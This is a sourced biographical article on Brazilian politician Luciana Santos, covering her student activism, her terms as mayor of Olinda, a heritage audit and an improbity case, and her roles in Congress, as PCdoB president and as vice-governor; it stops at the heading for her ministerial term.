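# Luciana Santos: from mayor of Olinda to Brazil's Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation

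## Engineering training, student politics and first offices, to 2000

Luciana Barbosa de Oliveira Santos, born in Recife on 29 December 1965, is a Brazilian electrical engineer and politician. She has led the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) since 2015 and the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) since 1 January 2023, and is the first woman to head the ministry. Her political base is the north-eastern state of Pernambuco, especially Olinda, a historic city next to Recife, the state capital.

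| Years | Office | How she came to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1996 | President of Pernambuco's weights and measures institute | State appointment |
| 1997–2000 | State deputy, Pernambuco | Alternate, then election in 1998 |
| 2001–2008 | Mayor of Olinda | Elections of 2000 and 2004 |
| 2009–2010 | State secretary of science, technology and environment | State appointment |
| 2011–2018 | Federal deputy for Pernambuco | Elections of 2010 and 2014 |
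| 2015– | National president of the PCdoB | Party election |
| 2019–2022 | Vice-governor of Pernambuco | Election of 2018 |
| 2023– | Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation | Presidential appointment |

She also lost elections for Olinda's city council in 1992, the state assembly in 1994, mayor of Olinda in 2016 and vice-governor in 2022. By the end of 2026, her position as minister was in doubt. According to JC's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026), President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wanted João Campos, a former mayor of Recife, to run the ministry in Lula's fourth term. On 4 December, Melo (2026) reported in *João Campos vai à mesa com Lula* that the two men were still negotiating.

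### The Communist Party of Brazil

Two Brazilian communist parties with almost the same name go back to the one founded in 1922. The original party spent most of its life underground. It was briefly legal after 1945, lost its registration in 1947, and began to break up after 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to the Soviet party congress. At the start of the 1960s its leaders, hoping the electoral court would register them, changed the name from Communist Party of Brazil to Brazilian Communist Party and kept the initials PCB. A group around João Amazonas, Maurício Grabois and Pedro Pomar, still loyal to Stalin and drawn to Mao's China, refused to follow them. In February 1962 the group held its own conference and took back the old name, with the new initials PCdoB. Meirelles and Figueiredo point out in *O Partido Comunista do Brasil na mídia e nas eleições* that Amazonas's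 group did not regard this as a split. It saw itself as continuing the party of 1922.

The military seized power two years later, and the PCdoB chose armed struggle. From 1966 it moved militants into the Araguaia region, in the south of the Amazonian state of Pará, to prepare a Maoist peasant war. It had about 60 people there in three bases when the army found them in 1972. By 1975 the army had destroyed the force, and most of the guerrillas are still on Brazil's official list of the disappeared. The party survived partly because members of another left-wing group, Ação Popular, joined it. It also turned to legal politics, working inside the MDB, the opposition party the regime tolerated, and campaigning for an amnesty, the repeal of the emergency laws and a constituent assembly. The party gained legal registration in 1985, when civilian government returned.

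In 1986 the newly legal PCdoB ran candidates under its own name only where they could win, and elsewhere placed them on the lists of the PMDB, the MDB's successor. At its congress in May 1988, the party turned towards the Workers' Party (PT), led by Lula, then best known as a trade unionist. In 1989 it joined the front behind Lula's first presidential campaign, which he lost in the runoff to Fernando Collor, and it has supported the PT in presidential elections since. Meirelles and Figueiredo count five PCdoB federal deputies in 1990 (one of them, Renildo Calheiros, from Pernambuco), ten in 1994 and eleven in 1998, in a chamber of about 500. In 2000 the party ran 26 candidates for mayor, and only Santos, in Olinda, won.

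In a 2016 interview with Segurado, Malina and Chicarino, in *Mulheres na política*, Santos described the PCdoB, a small party, as a party of the 365 days of the year, whose activists see a term in office as only a passing stage. The political scientist Scott Mainwaring, whom Meirelles and Figueiredo quote, similarly put it among the few Brazilian parties with disciplined deputies, close ties to unions and social movements, and an organisation that stays active between elections.

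### How Brazil fills these offices

Candidates for mayor and governor each run on a joint ticket with a deputy, so a vote for a governor is also a vote for the vice-governor. If no ticket gets more than half of the valid votes, the top two meet in a runoff. For mayors, this applies only in municipalities with more than 200,000 voters, such as Olinda. Terms last four years, and since 1997 mayors and governors have been able to seek a second consecutive term.

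Federal deputies, state deputies and city councillors win their seats by open-list proportional representation. The whole state (or city, for councillors) is a single constituency, and most voters pick an individual candidate. The electoral court adds up the votes for everyone on each list, divides the seats among the lists in proportion, and gives each list's seats to the candidates with the most votes. Those who miss out become alternates (*suplentes*), ranked by votes, and the next in line takes over if an elected member resigns, dies or leaves for an executive post. Until a reform took effect in 2020, parties could also form coalitions and run joint lists.

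This makes even weak candidates useful. Mainwaring observed that each adds a few votes to the list's total and so may help it win another seat. A small party in a large coalition can also get its best-known candidate elected with the help of its allies' votes. Santos ran for the assembly on the lists of one such coalition, the Popular Front of Pernambuco, formed around the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB).

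### University and the student movement

Santos's father, a member of the Communist Party, was a political prisoner in the 1970s, when she was a child. She told Segurado and colleagues that their home was afterwards full of political argument, and that she admired the people she heard there describing torture they had barely survived. Her father also often talked about the student movement, and she said she joined it as a matter of course.

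She studied electrical engineering at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE), in Recife. In 1985 she was president of the engineering and computing students' directorate. She later joined the leadership of the university-wide student directorate, became a member of the PCdoB in 1987, and was regional vice-president of the National Union of Students (UNE) from 1989 to 1991.

Control of UNE was valuable to any party of the left. Students had founded the union in 1937. The dictatorship drove it underground, and in 1968 police arrested some 700 people at a clandestine congress in Ibiúna, in the state of São Paulo. It regained legal status in 1985, the same year as the PCdoB, which by Segurado and colleagues' account has controlled it for most of the past four decades. Rival currents accuse the party of turning the union into its own apparatus and making it too bureaucratic. Santos therefore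 rose in UNE as a member of the party that ran it, and her post there is evidence of her standing among young communists at least as much as of her following among students at large. This route was common, and Meirelles and Figueiredo place her among the PCdoB's traditional candidates, who were formed inside the organisation, in contrast to the singers and television personalities it recruited in the 2000s.

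Whether she ever practised as an engineer is uncertain. The career summaries in Tosta (2023), *Entrevista com a Ministra Luciana Barbosa de Oliveira Santos* and Brasil de Fato (2022) list student posts, candidacies and public offices, but no engineering job. A second Brasil de Fato article, on her nomination as minister, calls her an engineer "por formação" (by training), a phrase usually used for someone who has a degree but does other work. The only gap in these summaries when she might have worked as an engineer is between the end of her UNE term in 1991 and her first public appointment in 1995. She had graduated by the time of her first candidacy, in 1992, but there is no positive evidence that she held an engineering job in those years.

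### Two defeats and an appointment

That first candidacy was for the city council of Olinda. She did not win a seat but finished as first alternate, next in line if a councillor on her list left. Two years later, in 1994, she ran for the state assembly on the list of the Popular Front, an alliance of the PSB, the PT, the PCdoB and four other parties. She received 14,126 votes and again finished as an alternate.

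The front did much better than Santos, and its candidate for governor, Miguel Arraes of the PSB, won. From 1995 to 1996 she was president of the state's weights and measures institute (IPEM), her first public office. Bodies of this kind check shop scales, fuel pumps and the contents of packaged goods. Of all her posts before the ministry, this was probably the closest to her degree, although she was a manager appointed by the state government rather than a working engineer. Accounts of her career don't describe how she ran the institute.

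### The state assembly

She left the institute for the assembly, where a place on the 1994 list had opened up. Brasil de Fato dates this to 1996, but *Expressões do machismo na Assembleia Legislativa de Pernambuco* (Silva, 2023), a master's dissertation on the assembly's women members, gives 1997. So does Tosta, citing the ministry's website, and Santos herself said "97" in the 2016 interview. Silva's biographical note calls Santos a sitting federal deputy, so its text must date from before 2019; it probably comes from a booklet about women members that the assembly published in 2016. The roll of members would be better evidence, but 1997 is clearly the better supported year. The electoral calendar may explain the confusion. State deputies who won town halls in the October 1996 municipal elections had to give up their seats around the turn of the year. Silva mentions one, Rosa Barros, who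 left to become mayor of Arcoverde. An alternate could therefore have known in late 1996 of a seat that she took up in 1997.

Santos said in 2016 that the PCdoB had gone ten years without a seat in the assembly when she arrived, and that she was only the third woman in its history. The second claim is wrong, since Silva lists seven women before her, starting with Adalgisa Cavalcanti, who took her seat in 1947. Cavalcanti, also a communist, lost her seat within months when the courts cancelled the party's registration, and police arrested her nine times in the years that followed. Santos was still right that few women have served in the assembly. Silva estimates that about 40 women and 930 men have done so in nearly two centuries.

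A state deputy can propose laws, question the governor's secretaries and scrutinise state spending, but has no budget or department to run. Santos led the PCdoB's group and was vice-president of the environment committee. Under the assembly's rules, a party leader speaks for the party on the floor, guides its votes and chooses its committee members. Deputies do most of their work on the text of bills in committee. Silva singles out one law from Santos's time there, number 11.628 of 1998, which entitled people over 65 to half-price admission at places of leisure and entertainment. It was a small and probably popular measure, and it became law in the year she next faced the voters.

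In October 1998 she received 26,594 votes, nearly twice her total of four years before. It was the first election she had won, although biographies usually call it a re-election. Each of the assembly's 49 seats was worth roughly 2 per cent of the vote, and Santos had 0.89 per cent. She got in because the Popular Front, by then an alliance of ten parties, had enough votes in total to give her a seat. Few deputies in this system reach the threshold for a seat alone, but her result does show how much a communist in Pernambuco needed the PSB and the PT.

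The same election put Santos in opposition. Arraes, whose government had given her her first appointment, lost the governorship to Jarbas Vasconcelos of the PMDB. She served about half of her new term in the assembly, then won the 2000 election for mayor of Olinda and resigned her seat to take office.

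## Mayor of Olinda, 2001 to 2008

When Santos took office on 1 January 2001, Olinda had about 368,000 residents in some 40 square kilometres. More recently, *Consórcio arremata leilão para PPP de Iluminação Pública de Olinda*, from Prefeitura de Olinda, put the population at about 400,000, but the 2022 census counted about 350,000. Portuguese colonists founded the town in 1535 and made it the seat of the sugar-producing captaincy of Pernambuco. Dutch troops burned it in 1631, and its churches, convents and rows of coloured houses date largely from the rebuilding. The port of Recife later overtook Olinda. UNESCO made the historic centre a World Heritage site in 1982.

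The centre is a small part of the municipality. Most residents live in districts such as Peixinhos, beside the flood-prone Beberibe river, and Águas Compridas, on hillsides where heavy rain causes landslides. Many work in Recife, and Olinda has little industry, which limits the municipal budget. Brazilian municipalities collect taxes on property and services and receive shares of state and federal taxes. Their share of the state sales tax depends mainly on the value that businesses add within their borders.

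A mayor's powers are much wider than a state deputy's. Santos appointed the heads of the city's departments, drew up the budget and signed or vetoed bills the city council passed. Her administration was responsible for nurseries and primary schools, basic health care, drainage, street lighting, building permits and organising carnival. The state ran the police, the water supply and the sewers. Much of the budget was already committed, because Brazilian cities must spend at least a quarter of their tax revenue on education and, since 2004, at least 15 per cent on health.

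### The elections of 2000 and 2004

In 2000 Santos ran for the Olinda Popular Opposition, a coalition of the PCdoB, the PT, the PSB and three smaller parties. Her running mate, Paulo Valença, was also a communist, so neither the PT nor the PSB had a place on the ticket. She received 59,066 votes (30.72 per cent) in the first round and 107,739 (52.34 per cent) in the runoff, which she won by fewer than 10,000 votes. She had won her state assembly seat through the total vote of a list, but to become mayor she had to persuade people whose first choice was someone else. At least 45 per cent of her runoff voters had not chosen her in the first round.

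Meirelles and Figueiredo note that the left-wing opposition to President Fernando Henrique Cardoso, led by the PT, won many of the state capitals that year, including São Paulo. At the same time, the PCdoB, which had mostly backed other parties' candidates for mayor, began to put forward its own. It also ran 46 candidates for deputy mayor and elected 18 councillors in 13 state capitals, 60 per cent more than before. Santos's victory was the party's only one in a mayoral race, and Meirelles and Figueiredo consider it a great feat because of the size of the city.

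They also date the party's first elected mayors to that year, which would make Santos the first. This claim is doubtful, because Segurado and colleagues record one PCdoB mayor elected in 1986. That date is doubtful too, since Brazil held its general municipal elections in 1985 and 1988, though the mayor may have won a separate local election. Neither paper is fully reliable on such details. Segurado and colleagues place Santos's time as a federal deputy before her time as mayor, and Meirelles and Figueiredo call Olinda the capital of Pernambuco. Whether Santos was the first may also depend on whom one counts as a PCdoB mayor, because some communists still ran on the lists of the PMDB in the 1980s.

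Meirelles and Figueiredo describe how Santos's campaigns joined her life story to the party's history until the two were hard to tell apart. She spoke about local demands in terms of national politics and stayed in close touch with the national leadership. She also claimed authority from having lived through events that others only talked about. She had lived through the student movement and her father's imprisonment, but she was a child during the Araguaia guerrilla war and joined the party two years after it became legal. Meirelles and Figueiredo analyse how she presented herself, but do not use polling on why people voted for her. Her gain of nearly 49,000 votes between the rounds suggests that communist history was not what drew many of her supporters.

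In 2004 she won in the first round, with 121,483 votes, or 55.78 per cent. Valença was again her running mate, but the coalition had moved to the right. The PT and the small, rebuilt PCB remained, but the PSB had left. The new members included the Progressive Party (PP), descended from the military regime's party, and the Liberal Party (PL), the party of Lula's vice-president. Both supported Lula's government in Congress, so the alliance in Olinda now resembled the one in Brasília. The PCdoB elected ten mayors that year, so a mayor from the party was no longer an exception.

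### Allies, money and the participatory budget

Santos told Segurado and colleagues in 2016 that running the city had been the most important experience of her career, and that one year of it had matured her as much as her years in the student movement and the assembly. She said that a deputy can concentrate on a few subjects, while a mayor has to deal with very different people and political forces, make departments work together, and listen patiently to residents.

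She also said that a lack of allies had made the work harder, because conservative parties governed the state and Cardoso was president, and that this changed with Lula's election. Her account fits the dates only in part. She had opponents at both levels in 2001 and 2002. From 2003 she had an ally in Brasília, where the PCdoB held the ministry of sport, but Jarbas Vasconcelos and then his deputy governed Pernambuco until the end of 2006. She had allies at both levels only in her last two years, after Eduardo Campos of the PSB became governor. Such allies matter to a city with little revenue of its own, because much federal and state money for public works comes through agreements that ministers and governors can speed up or delay. However, she was explaining her own record as a politician, and she gave no figures for money refused or received.

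Olinda had a participatory budget in her first term, which Duchrow (2004) studied in a master's dissertation, *Participação social no planejamento e gestão urbana*. The PT had made this method famous in Porto Alegre from 1989. Residents meet in district assemblies, rank the works they want, such as paving, drains or a clinic, and elect delegates who negotiate the final list with the city government. The council must still pass the budget. Residents usually decide only about investment, which is what remains after salaries, debts and compulsory spending. In a poor city this is a small sum, so the method can change which works are done first without much changing how many the city can afford.

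### Prizes

Tosta, citing the ministry's official profile, lists three prizes for Santos's administrations:

- Child-Friendly Mayor, from the Abrinq Foundation
- Expression in Administration, from the Casa do Administrador de Pernambuco, an administrators' association
- the Governador Barbosa Lima Sobrinho prize, in the category of entrepreneurial mayor, from the newspaper *Diario de Pernambuco*

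The list has no dates or criteria, and no figures for housing, drainage, schools or health, the services by which most residents would judge a mayor.

The Abrinq prize is the easiest to interpret. The foundation, which the toy manufacturers' association set up in 1990 to defend children's rights, invites mayors to join a programme at the start of their term. Those who join promise to give priority to children, and then report on their policies, their spending and the work of local children's councils. The foundation assesses these reports and rewards the mayors who meet its standard. This outside assessment covers only mayors who volunteer, and it relies heavily on information from their own city governments. The prize rewards planning and commitment more than measured changes in children's health or schooling. Judging by their names, the other two prizes appear to reward good management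 and support for local business.

### The audit of the historic centre

A much more detailed outside assessment came in 2006, when Olinda was Brazilian Capital of Culture and the state audit court (TCE-PE) examined how the city protected its historic centre. The court checks the accounts of the state and its municipalities, and also carries out performance audits, which assess whether policies work.

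Olinda's protection system rested on a municipal law of 1979. It consisted of a preservation council, the department for heritage, culture and tourism, and the department for planning and the environment, which controlled building. TCE-PE's *Relatório do Segundo Monitoramento de Auditoria Operacional* (2012) sets out the five problems that the auditors found in 2006:

- The responsible bodies were poorly organised and short of staff, money and technical skills.
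- They did not work together closely enough.
- The city had no regulated preservation fund.
- Teaching residents about their heritage was insufficient, disjointed and not a priority.
- The heritage department had not organised itself to find partners who could pay for more of this teaching.

The court made 18 recommendations, nine to the city government as a whole and the rest to the two departments. Some were quite basic, such as letting heritage staff review the public works department's projects in the historic centre and telling them when inspectors found irregular building work. These requests suggest that Santos's public works department could alter the historic centre without properly consulting heritage staff. The court also asked for a maintenance plan for monuments and public spaces, regular inspections, performance indicators and an update of the 1979 law.

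In November 2007 the mayor's office sent the court a revised action plan with a deadline for each step, the last in October 2008. Santos left office two months after that final deadline. Renildo Calheiros, a PCdoB politician who had been a federal deputy in the 1990s, succeeded her. A week before the handover, a new law reorganised the city administration and narrowed the responsibilities of both departments.

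TCE-PE opened its first follow-up in 2008, and its staff completed the *Relatório Consolidado do Primeiro Monitoramento de Auditoria Operacional* in September 2009. In 2010 the court judged the management of the heritage system "regular with reservations", a pass with criticism, and ordered a second follow-up. By August 2012 the results were poor:

| State of the 18 recommendations, August 2012 | Number |
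|---|---|
| Carried out | 3 |
| Under way | 2 |
| Not carried out | 9 |
| No longer applicable | 4 |

Three of the five original problems remained, and the other two had become less serious. By then Calheiros had been mayor for more than three and a half years, so much of the responsibility was his. But the original findings date from Santos's sixth year in office, and her administration had chosen the October 2008 deadline that the city missed. Some of the weaknesses may well have predated her government. The audit is still better evidence of her record on heritage than the prizes, because the auditors chose what to examine and came back to check.

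### The street-lighting case

In early November 2019, when Santos was vice-governor, the news site G1 reported that the state's courts had convicted her of administrative improbity. The case concerned a 2004 tender, in the last year of her first term, for a contract to manage Olinda's electricity and lighting network. According to The Rio Times' *Communist, Lula da Silva’s future Minister of Science has already been convicted*, the court held Santos and her staff responsible for a fraudulent contract. The court fined her five times her salary as mayor and made her ineligible for office for six years.

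The Rio Times based its article on the conservative magazine Revista Oeste and published it when Santos was about to become a minister. G1's earlier report supports the conviction and the six years, so neither depends on a hostile source. The Rio Times does not name the contractor or give the contract's value. It also does not separate Santos's conduct from that of her staff, although a mayor who arranges a fraudulent tender has done something far worse than one who signs a contract that her staff have rigged.

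Santos replied that the conviction did not prove any misuse of public money and that the state audit court had approved the work. Neither point was a complete defence under the law as it stood in 2019, because a judge could punish a breach of the principles of public administration without finding a financial loss, and an audit court's approval did not bind the judge. Both points became stronger in 2021, when Congress narrowed the law. Improbity now requires intent, a conviction for harming the treasury requires an actual loss, and judges must take the audit courts' findings into account. In August 2022 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that judges must also look for intent in older cases that are still open.

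Santos appealed, and The Rio Times reported that the second instance had not yet ruled when she was minister-designate, at the end of 2022. This probably explains how she could run for vice-governor again that year. Under the improbity law, a suspension of political rights takes effect only when a conviction is final. A separate law on eligibility can bar a candidate earlier, but the Superior Electoral Court, or TSE, applies it only when four conditions are met together:

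- The sentence suspends the person's political rights.
- The decision is final or comes from a panel of judges.
- The improbity was intentional.
- It caused both a loss to the treasury and illicit enrichment.

The 2019 conviction was a first-instance decision, which in Brazil normally comes from a single judge, so it would have failed the second condition. First-instance judges belong to the state court of justice, so a headline about a conviction by that court can easily make readers think a panel had already ruled. The fourth condition may also have been missing. Under the law in force in 2019, the six-year penalty fell within the range for harming the treasury (five to eight years) and below the range for illicit enrichment (eight to ten). This suggests that the judge did not find that Santos had enriched herself, although the TSE also counts the enrichment of others, such as a contractor.

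It is unclear whether the appeal court has cleared Santos, has upheld her conviction subject to further appeal, or has yet to decide. A final conviction that suspended her political rights is unlikely, because she became a minister in January 2023, after the appeal, and the constitution requires ministers to have those rights.

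## State secretary, federal deputy, party president and vice-governor, 2009 to 2022

In 2009, soon after Santos left office as mayor of Olinda, Eduardo Campos, governor of Pernambuco since 2007, made her state secretary of science, technology and environment. It was her first job in science policy, and she held it for little more than a year. Campos was a grandson of Miguel Arraes, whose government had given Santos her first public post.

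### The state secretariat

A state secretary is the equivalent of a minister. The governor appoints and can dismiss her, and she runs a department and oversees the bodies attached to it. TCE-PE's *Gestão Administrativa do Estado*, a review of the state administration in 2010, lists four bodies under Santos's department: the University of Pernambuco (UPE), the research foundation Facepe, the environmental agency CPRH, and the administration of Fernando de Noronha, an archipelago in the Atlantic. The department itself was small. At the end of 2010, after Santos had left, it had 12 permanent civil servants, 162 temporary staff and 27 political appointees. UPE had more than 5,000 permanent employees, and Facepe had none. A secretary could start programmes with this staff, but there would be few career officials to continue them.

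The most important change of her time as secretary was probably the end of tuition fees at UPE, which Brasil de Fato (2022) puts first among her department's measures. This needed the governor's backing and state money, so the credit is not hers alone. The department also opened science clubs in ten towns of the interior, modelled on the state's science museum, and connected 50 places in Greater Recife to a digital network. A second round of the Pappe Subvenção grant scheme paid small firms to do research, with money from Facepe and the federal innovation agency Finep. Brasil de Fato does not report how many students or firms benefited, or what the clubs and the network achieved, so it does not show how well these measures worked.

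Her department produced a programme against desertification, *PAE Pernambuco* (SECTMA, 2009), with German technical help. Hélvio Polito, her deputy for the environment, coordinated it. In June 2010 the state adopted two laws, one on desertification and drought and the other on climate change. Calheiros (2010), in *Pernambuco cria política de combate à desertificação*, called the laws innovative but late, since some semi-arid land was already turning to desert. He added that environmental bills moved quickly only when the state government wanted something. His example was the recent permission to clear 691 hectares, 508 of them mangrove, to expand the port of Suape.

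Santos had probably left office by the time the governor signed the laws, because state secretaries who want to run for Congress must resign six months before the election, which in 2010 meant early April. Much of the preparation would have taken place during her term. The conflict between the port and the mangroves also fell within her area of government, but her position on it is unclear.

### Two elections to the Chamber

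In October 2010 Santos won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, with 105,253 votes (2.39 per cent). She kept it in 2014 with 85,053 votes (1.90 per cent), about a fifth fewer. Pernambuco has 25 federal deputies, so a seat takes about 4 per cent of the vote, and in both elections she again needed the votes of a larger list.

In 2010 the list included the PT, but by 2014 Campos had broken with President Dilma Rousseff of the PT to run against her. He died in a plane crash that August, but his coalition in Pernambuco held together, and its 15 parties included the PSDB and the Democrats, Rousseff's main opponents in Congress. The PCdoB supported Rousseff for president but stayed with the PSB in the state, so Santos's votes counted towards a total that also elected some of Rousseff's opponents.

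Santos told Segurado and colleagues that she was the only woman in the state's delegation in 2016. By her count, she was the third woman to represent Pernambuco in the Chamber, after Cristina Tavares and Ana Arraes, Campos's mother.

### Committees and laws

Santos sat on the standing committees for science, communications and information technology, for urban development, and for culture, where she was vice-chair. She led the PCdoB's deputies from 2012 to 2013, and Segurado and colleagues credit her skill as a negotiator in that role for her rise to the party presidency. In 2015, DIAP (2015), a research body supported by trade unions, added her to its annual list of the most influential members of Congress. She became party president that year, so her inclusion may reflect that office as much as her legislative work.

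She also joined temporary committees on three measures that became law. The first was a bill for a national science code, meant to make it easier for public research institutions to buy equipment and work with companies. Bruno Araújo, a PSDB deputy from Pernambuco, introduced it in 2011. Sibá Machado of the PT presented the committee's report in October 2013 (Câmara dos Deputados, 2013), and the Chamber passed the bill in July 2015. According to UNIFAL-MG, a federal university, the text let full-time professors spend up to 416 hours a year on innovation projects with companies. It also extended grants in such partnerships to technical and university students. The Senate approved the bill, and Rousseff signed it, with some vetoes, in January 2016.

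Lawyers and scientists thought some of these changes needed a firmer constitutional basis, so another committee that included Santos considered a constitutional amendment. The deputy Izalci Lucas wrote the report on it, and Congress enacted the amendment in February 2015. It allows governments to move money between categories of science spending without asking the legislature each time, and public research bodies to share staff and equipment with private ones.

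The third measure was the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, which Rousseff signed in April 2014. It requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It also made platforms liable for most user posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. The Supreme Federal Court partly struck down this protection in June 2025.

Santos had a say in the text of all three, but other deputies wrote the bills and the reports. The published summaries of her career list her committees but no law of her own. In the Chamber, she became familiar with the rules on research funding and partnerships that she later applied as minister.

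### The impeachment of Dilma Rousseff

Congress can remove a Brazilian president only for a "crime of responsibility", a category that includes breaches of budget law. In the request that reached the Chamber in 2015, Rousseff's accusers made two charges. The first was that her government had delayed repaying the state-owned Banco do Brasil for subsidised farm loans. They argued that this amounted to a loan from the bank to its owner, which the fiscal responsibility law forbids. The second was that she had authorised extra spending by decree, without the consent of Congress, when the government was missing its budget target.

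Congresso em Foco counted Santos among the most active defenders of Rousseff's mandate in the Chamber. The PCdoB and the PT called the impeachment a coup, and their argument ran in steps:

- A late payment is not a loan, and earlier governments had also paid state banks late.
- The decrees moved money within the budget without raising the overall limit on spending, and Congress itself relaxed the 2015 target that December.
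- There was therefore no crime. In a presidential system a legislature can't dismiss a president just because she has lost its support, as a parliament can dismiss a prime minister.

They also pointed to the motives of Eduardo Cunha, the Chamber's president. He accepted the request in December 2015, on the day PT deputies announced they would vote against him in an ethics case.

Those who voted for impeachment replied that these delays differed from earlier ones in their size. At the end of 2015 the government paid R$72.4 billion to clear debts of this kind. Supporters of impeachment argued that the practice had hidden the true state of public finances before the 2014 election, and that the decrees had taken away Congress's most basic power, control over spending. They rejected the word "coup" because the constitution provides for impeachment and the Supreme Federal Court had set the rules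 for this one. Many were also voting in response to a deep recession and the corruption scandal at the state oil company Petrobras, although neither was among the charges.

A panel of Senate experts examined the evidence in June 2016. It found no act by Rousseff in the delayed payments, but it did find that she had signed decrees that needed the consent of Congress. The defence was therefore stronger on the first charge. Whether the decrees were serious enough to remove an elected president was a political judgement, and Santos was in a small minority on it. The Chamber had voted on 17 April by 367 to 137 to send the case to the Senate, 25 votes more than the required two-thirds. Araújo, who wrote the science bill and had won his seat on the same list as Santos, cast the decisive 342nd vote. The Senate removed Rousseff on 31 August.

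### President of the party

Santos had been on the PCdoB's Central Committee since 2001 when she succeeded Renato Rabelo as party president in 2015. Members do not vote for the president directly. Under the rules for the party's sixteenth congress (PCdoB, 2025), local branches elect delegates to municipal conferences, which elect delegates to state conferences, which elect delegates to the national congress. The congress elects the Central Committee. *Comitê Central elege Comissão Política Nacional e Comissão Permanente* (PCdoB, 2021) shows that the committee elects the leading bodies, and in the usual practice of communist parties it also elects the president. With so many stages, open contests are rare, and candidates need the support of the existing leadership.

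Santos told Segurado and colleagues that she was only the party's third president since 1962. She said that communist parties had no tradition of changing their leaders and that João Amazonas had stayed almost as long as he was able, but that Rabelo had looked at parties abroad and decided this made no sense. She presented the change as a sign that the party was modernising. Turnover has still been slow, with Rabelo serving for more than 13 years and Santos keeping the post through the congresses of 2017, 2021 and 2025.

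Santos is now on leave from the PCdoB presidency. The leave probably began between June 2025, when she signed the congress notice as president, and June 2026, by which time the communist news site Vermelho was calling her the president on leave in *Arquivos Luciana Santos*. Nádia Campeão is interim president, according to Bezerra de Melo (2026), in *Lula se reúne com PCdoB na semana que vem*. Campeão was already the party's organisation secretary in 2022, when the PCdoB (2022) made her coordinator of the national executive under Santos. Santos still represents the party beside Campeão in its talks with Lula.

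### Surviving the performance threshold

A 2017 constitutional amendment posed the greatest danger to the party during her presidency. To reduce the number of small parties, Congress made public funds and free broadcast time depend on a party's result in the election for the Chamber of Deputies. In 2018 a party needed either 1.5 per cent of the national vote, with at least 1 per cent in each of nine states, or nine deputies from at least nine states. The requirement rises at each election until 2030.

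| Election | PCdoB deputies elected | Main requirement | How the party met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | None | |
| 2018 | 9 | 1.5% of votes or 9 deputies | By absorbing the PPL |
| 2022 | 6 | 2% of votes or 11 deputies | Through a federation |

In 2018 the PCdoB won about 1.4 per cent of the vote. It had nine deputies, but they did not represent nine states because two came from Bahia. Losing the money would have been serious because the party keeps a permanent organisation between elections. The Free Homeland Party (PPL), a small left-wing nationalist party that had also missed the threshold, agreed to dissolve itself into the PCdoB. In May 2019 the Superior Electoral Court approved the merger and added the two parties' votes together, which was enough to meet the threshold. João Vicente Goulart, the PPL's presidential candidate in 2018 and a son of the president whom the military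 overthrew in 1964, was elected to the PCdoB's political commission in 2021.

The merger saved the party's funding without giving it more deputies. The PCdoB (2021) reported having eight by October 2021 and hailed a new law on party federations as a major victory after Congress overrode President Jair Bolsonaro's veto. The party needed the law badly because Santos and many of her colleagues had won their seats through coalition lists, which had been banned since 2020. Parties in a federation can pool their votes again, and the electoral court counts them as one party for the threshold. In return, they must stay together nationwide for at least four years. A party that leaves early loses access to public party funds for the rest of the term and can't join a coalition or another federation for the next two elections.

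In 2022 the PCdoB formed a federation with the PT and the Green Party. The federation won about 80 seats, but the PCdoB's own total fell to six. Without partners, it would have needed 11 seats or a large enough share of the vote to stay in the system. The federation kept it there but made it more dependent on the PT, which has more than ten times as many deputies. The party's influence has never come only from its number of deputies. Bezerra de Melo (2026), in *Histórico pesa*, notes that it has held ministries in every PT federal government.

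### Defeat in Olinda

Five weeks after the Senate removed Rousseff, Santos ran again for mayor of Olinda. She received 32,929 votes, or 16.57 per cent, little more than a quarter of her total in 2004, and missed the runoff. Neither the PT nor the PSB was in her coalition this time, and the PSB ran Antônio Campos, Eduardo's brother, against her. The PT's unpopularity hurt its allies in many cities that year. Local causes must have mattered too, because the PCdoB had run Olinda for 16 years, the last eight under Renildo Calheiros, and voters who wanted a change had reason to choose another party. Santos kept her seat in the Chamber because deputies do not have to resign to run for mayor.

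### Vice-governor

In 2018 Governor Paulo Câmara of the PSB sought a second term with Santos as his running mate. The PSB had mostly voted to impeach Rousseff, but it now wanted to repair its alliance with the left. The PT withdrew its own candidate for governor, Marília Arraes, in exchange for the PSB's neutrality in the presidential election. Santos suited this arrangement because she was a communist who had defended Rousseff and stayed loyal to the PSB in Pernambuco. The 13-party coalition was still broad, and one of its Senate candidates was Jarbas Vasconcelos, whose victory in 1998 had put Santos in opposition.

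Câmara and Santos won in the first round with 1,918,219 votes, or 50.70 per cent, about 26,500 more than they needed to avoid a runoff. Santos became the first woman to serve as vice-governor of Pernambuco.

A vice-governor takes over when the governor is away or ill, and succeeds him if he dies, resigns or loses office. Otherwise her work depends on what he assigns her. The office has few resources of its own. At the end of 2010, the state audit court (TCE-PE) counted 25 political appointees and no permanent staff there, compared with 128 appointees in the governor's office. Santos had managed far more people and money as mayor.

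The clearest claim about her work is that she helped improve Facepe, the research foundation she had overseen as secretary. Folha's *O primeiro mês de governo Lula na ciência e meio ambiente* (2023) cites scientists who credited her with this. Their testimony carries some weight because researchers depend on Facepe for grants, but it doesn't include budgets or grant numbers that would show how much changed.

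Her part in the state's response to Covid-19 is harder to identify. In March 2020 the government promised 1,000 new hospital beds, and Câmara later announced that the state and the city of Recife had together opened 2,407, including 900 for intensive care. Câmara, the health secretary and the mayor of Recife led this effort, and there is no sign that Santos ran any part of it. She was more prominent in national politics. Her report to the party congress of October 2021, *Informe político ao 15º Congresso* (Santos, 2021), called for an end to what she described as Bolsonaro's authoritarian project.

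Câmara could not run again in 2022, so the PSB chose the federal deputy Danilo Cabral as its candidate for governor, with Santos again running for vice-governor. They came fourth with 885,994 votes, or 18.06 per cent. Lula supported the ticket and won almost two-thirds of Pernambuco's presidential vote in the same first round, so most of his voters there chose someone else for governor. Many of them probably preferred Marília Arraes, who had left the PT and led the first round. Folha describes strong public rejection of the outgoing government, in which Santos was vice-governor. The PSB had by then governed the state for 16 years.

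After Lula won the runoff on 30 October, Santos joined the political council of his transition team, and on 22 December he named her minister, according to Brasil de Fato's *Ex-líder estudantil, Luciana Santos será nova ministra da Ciência e Tecnologia* (2022).

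## Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since January 2023

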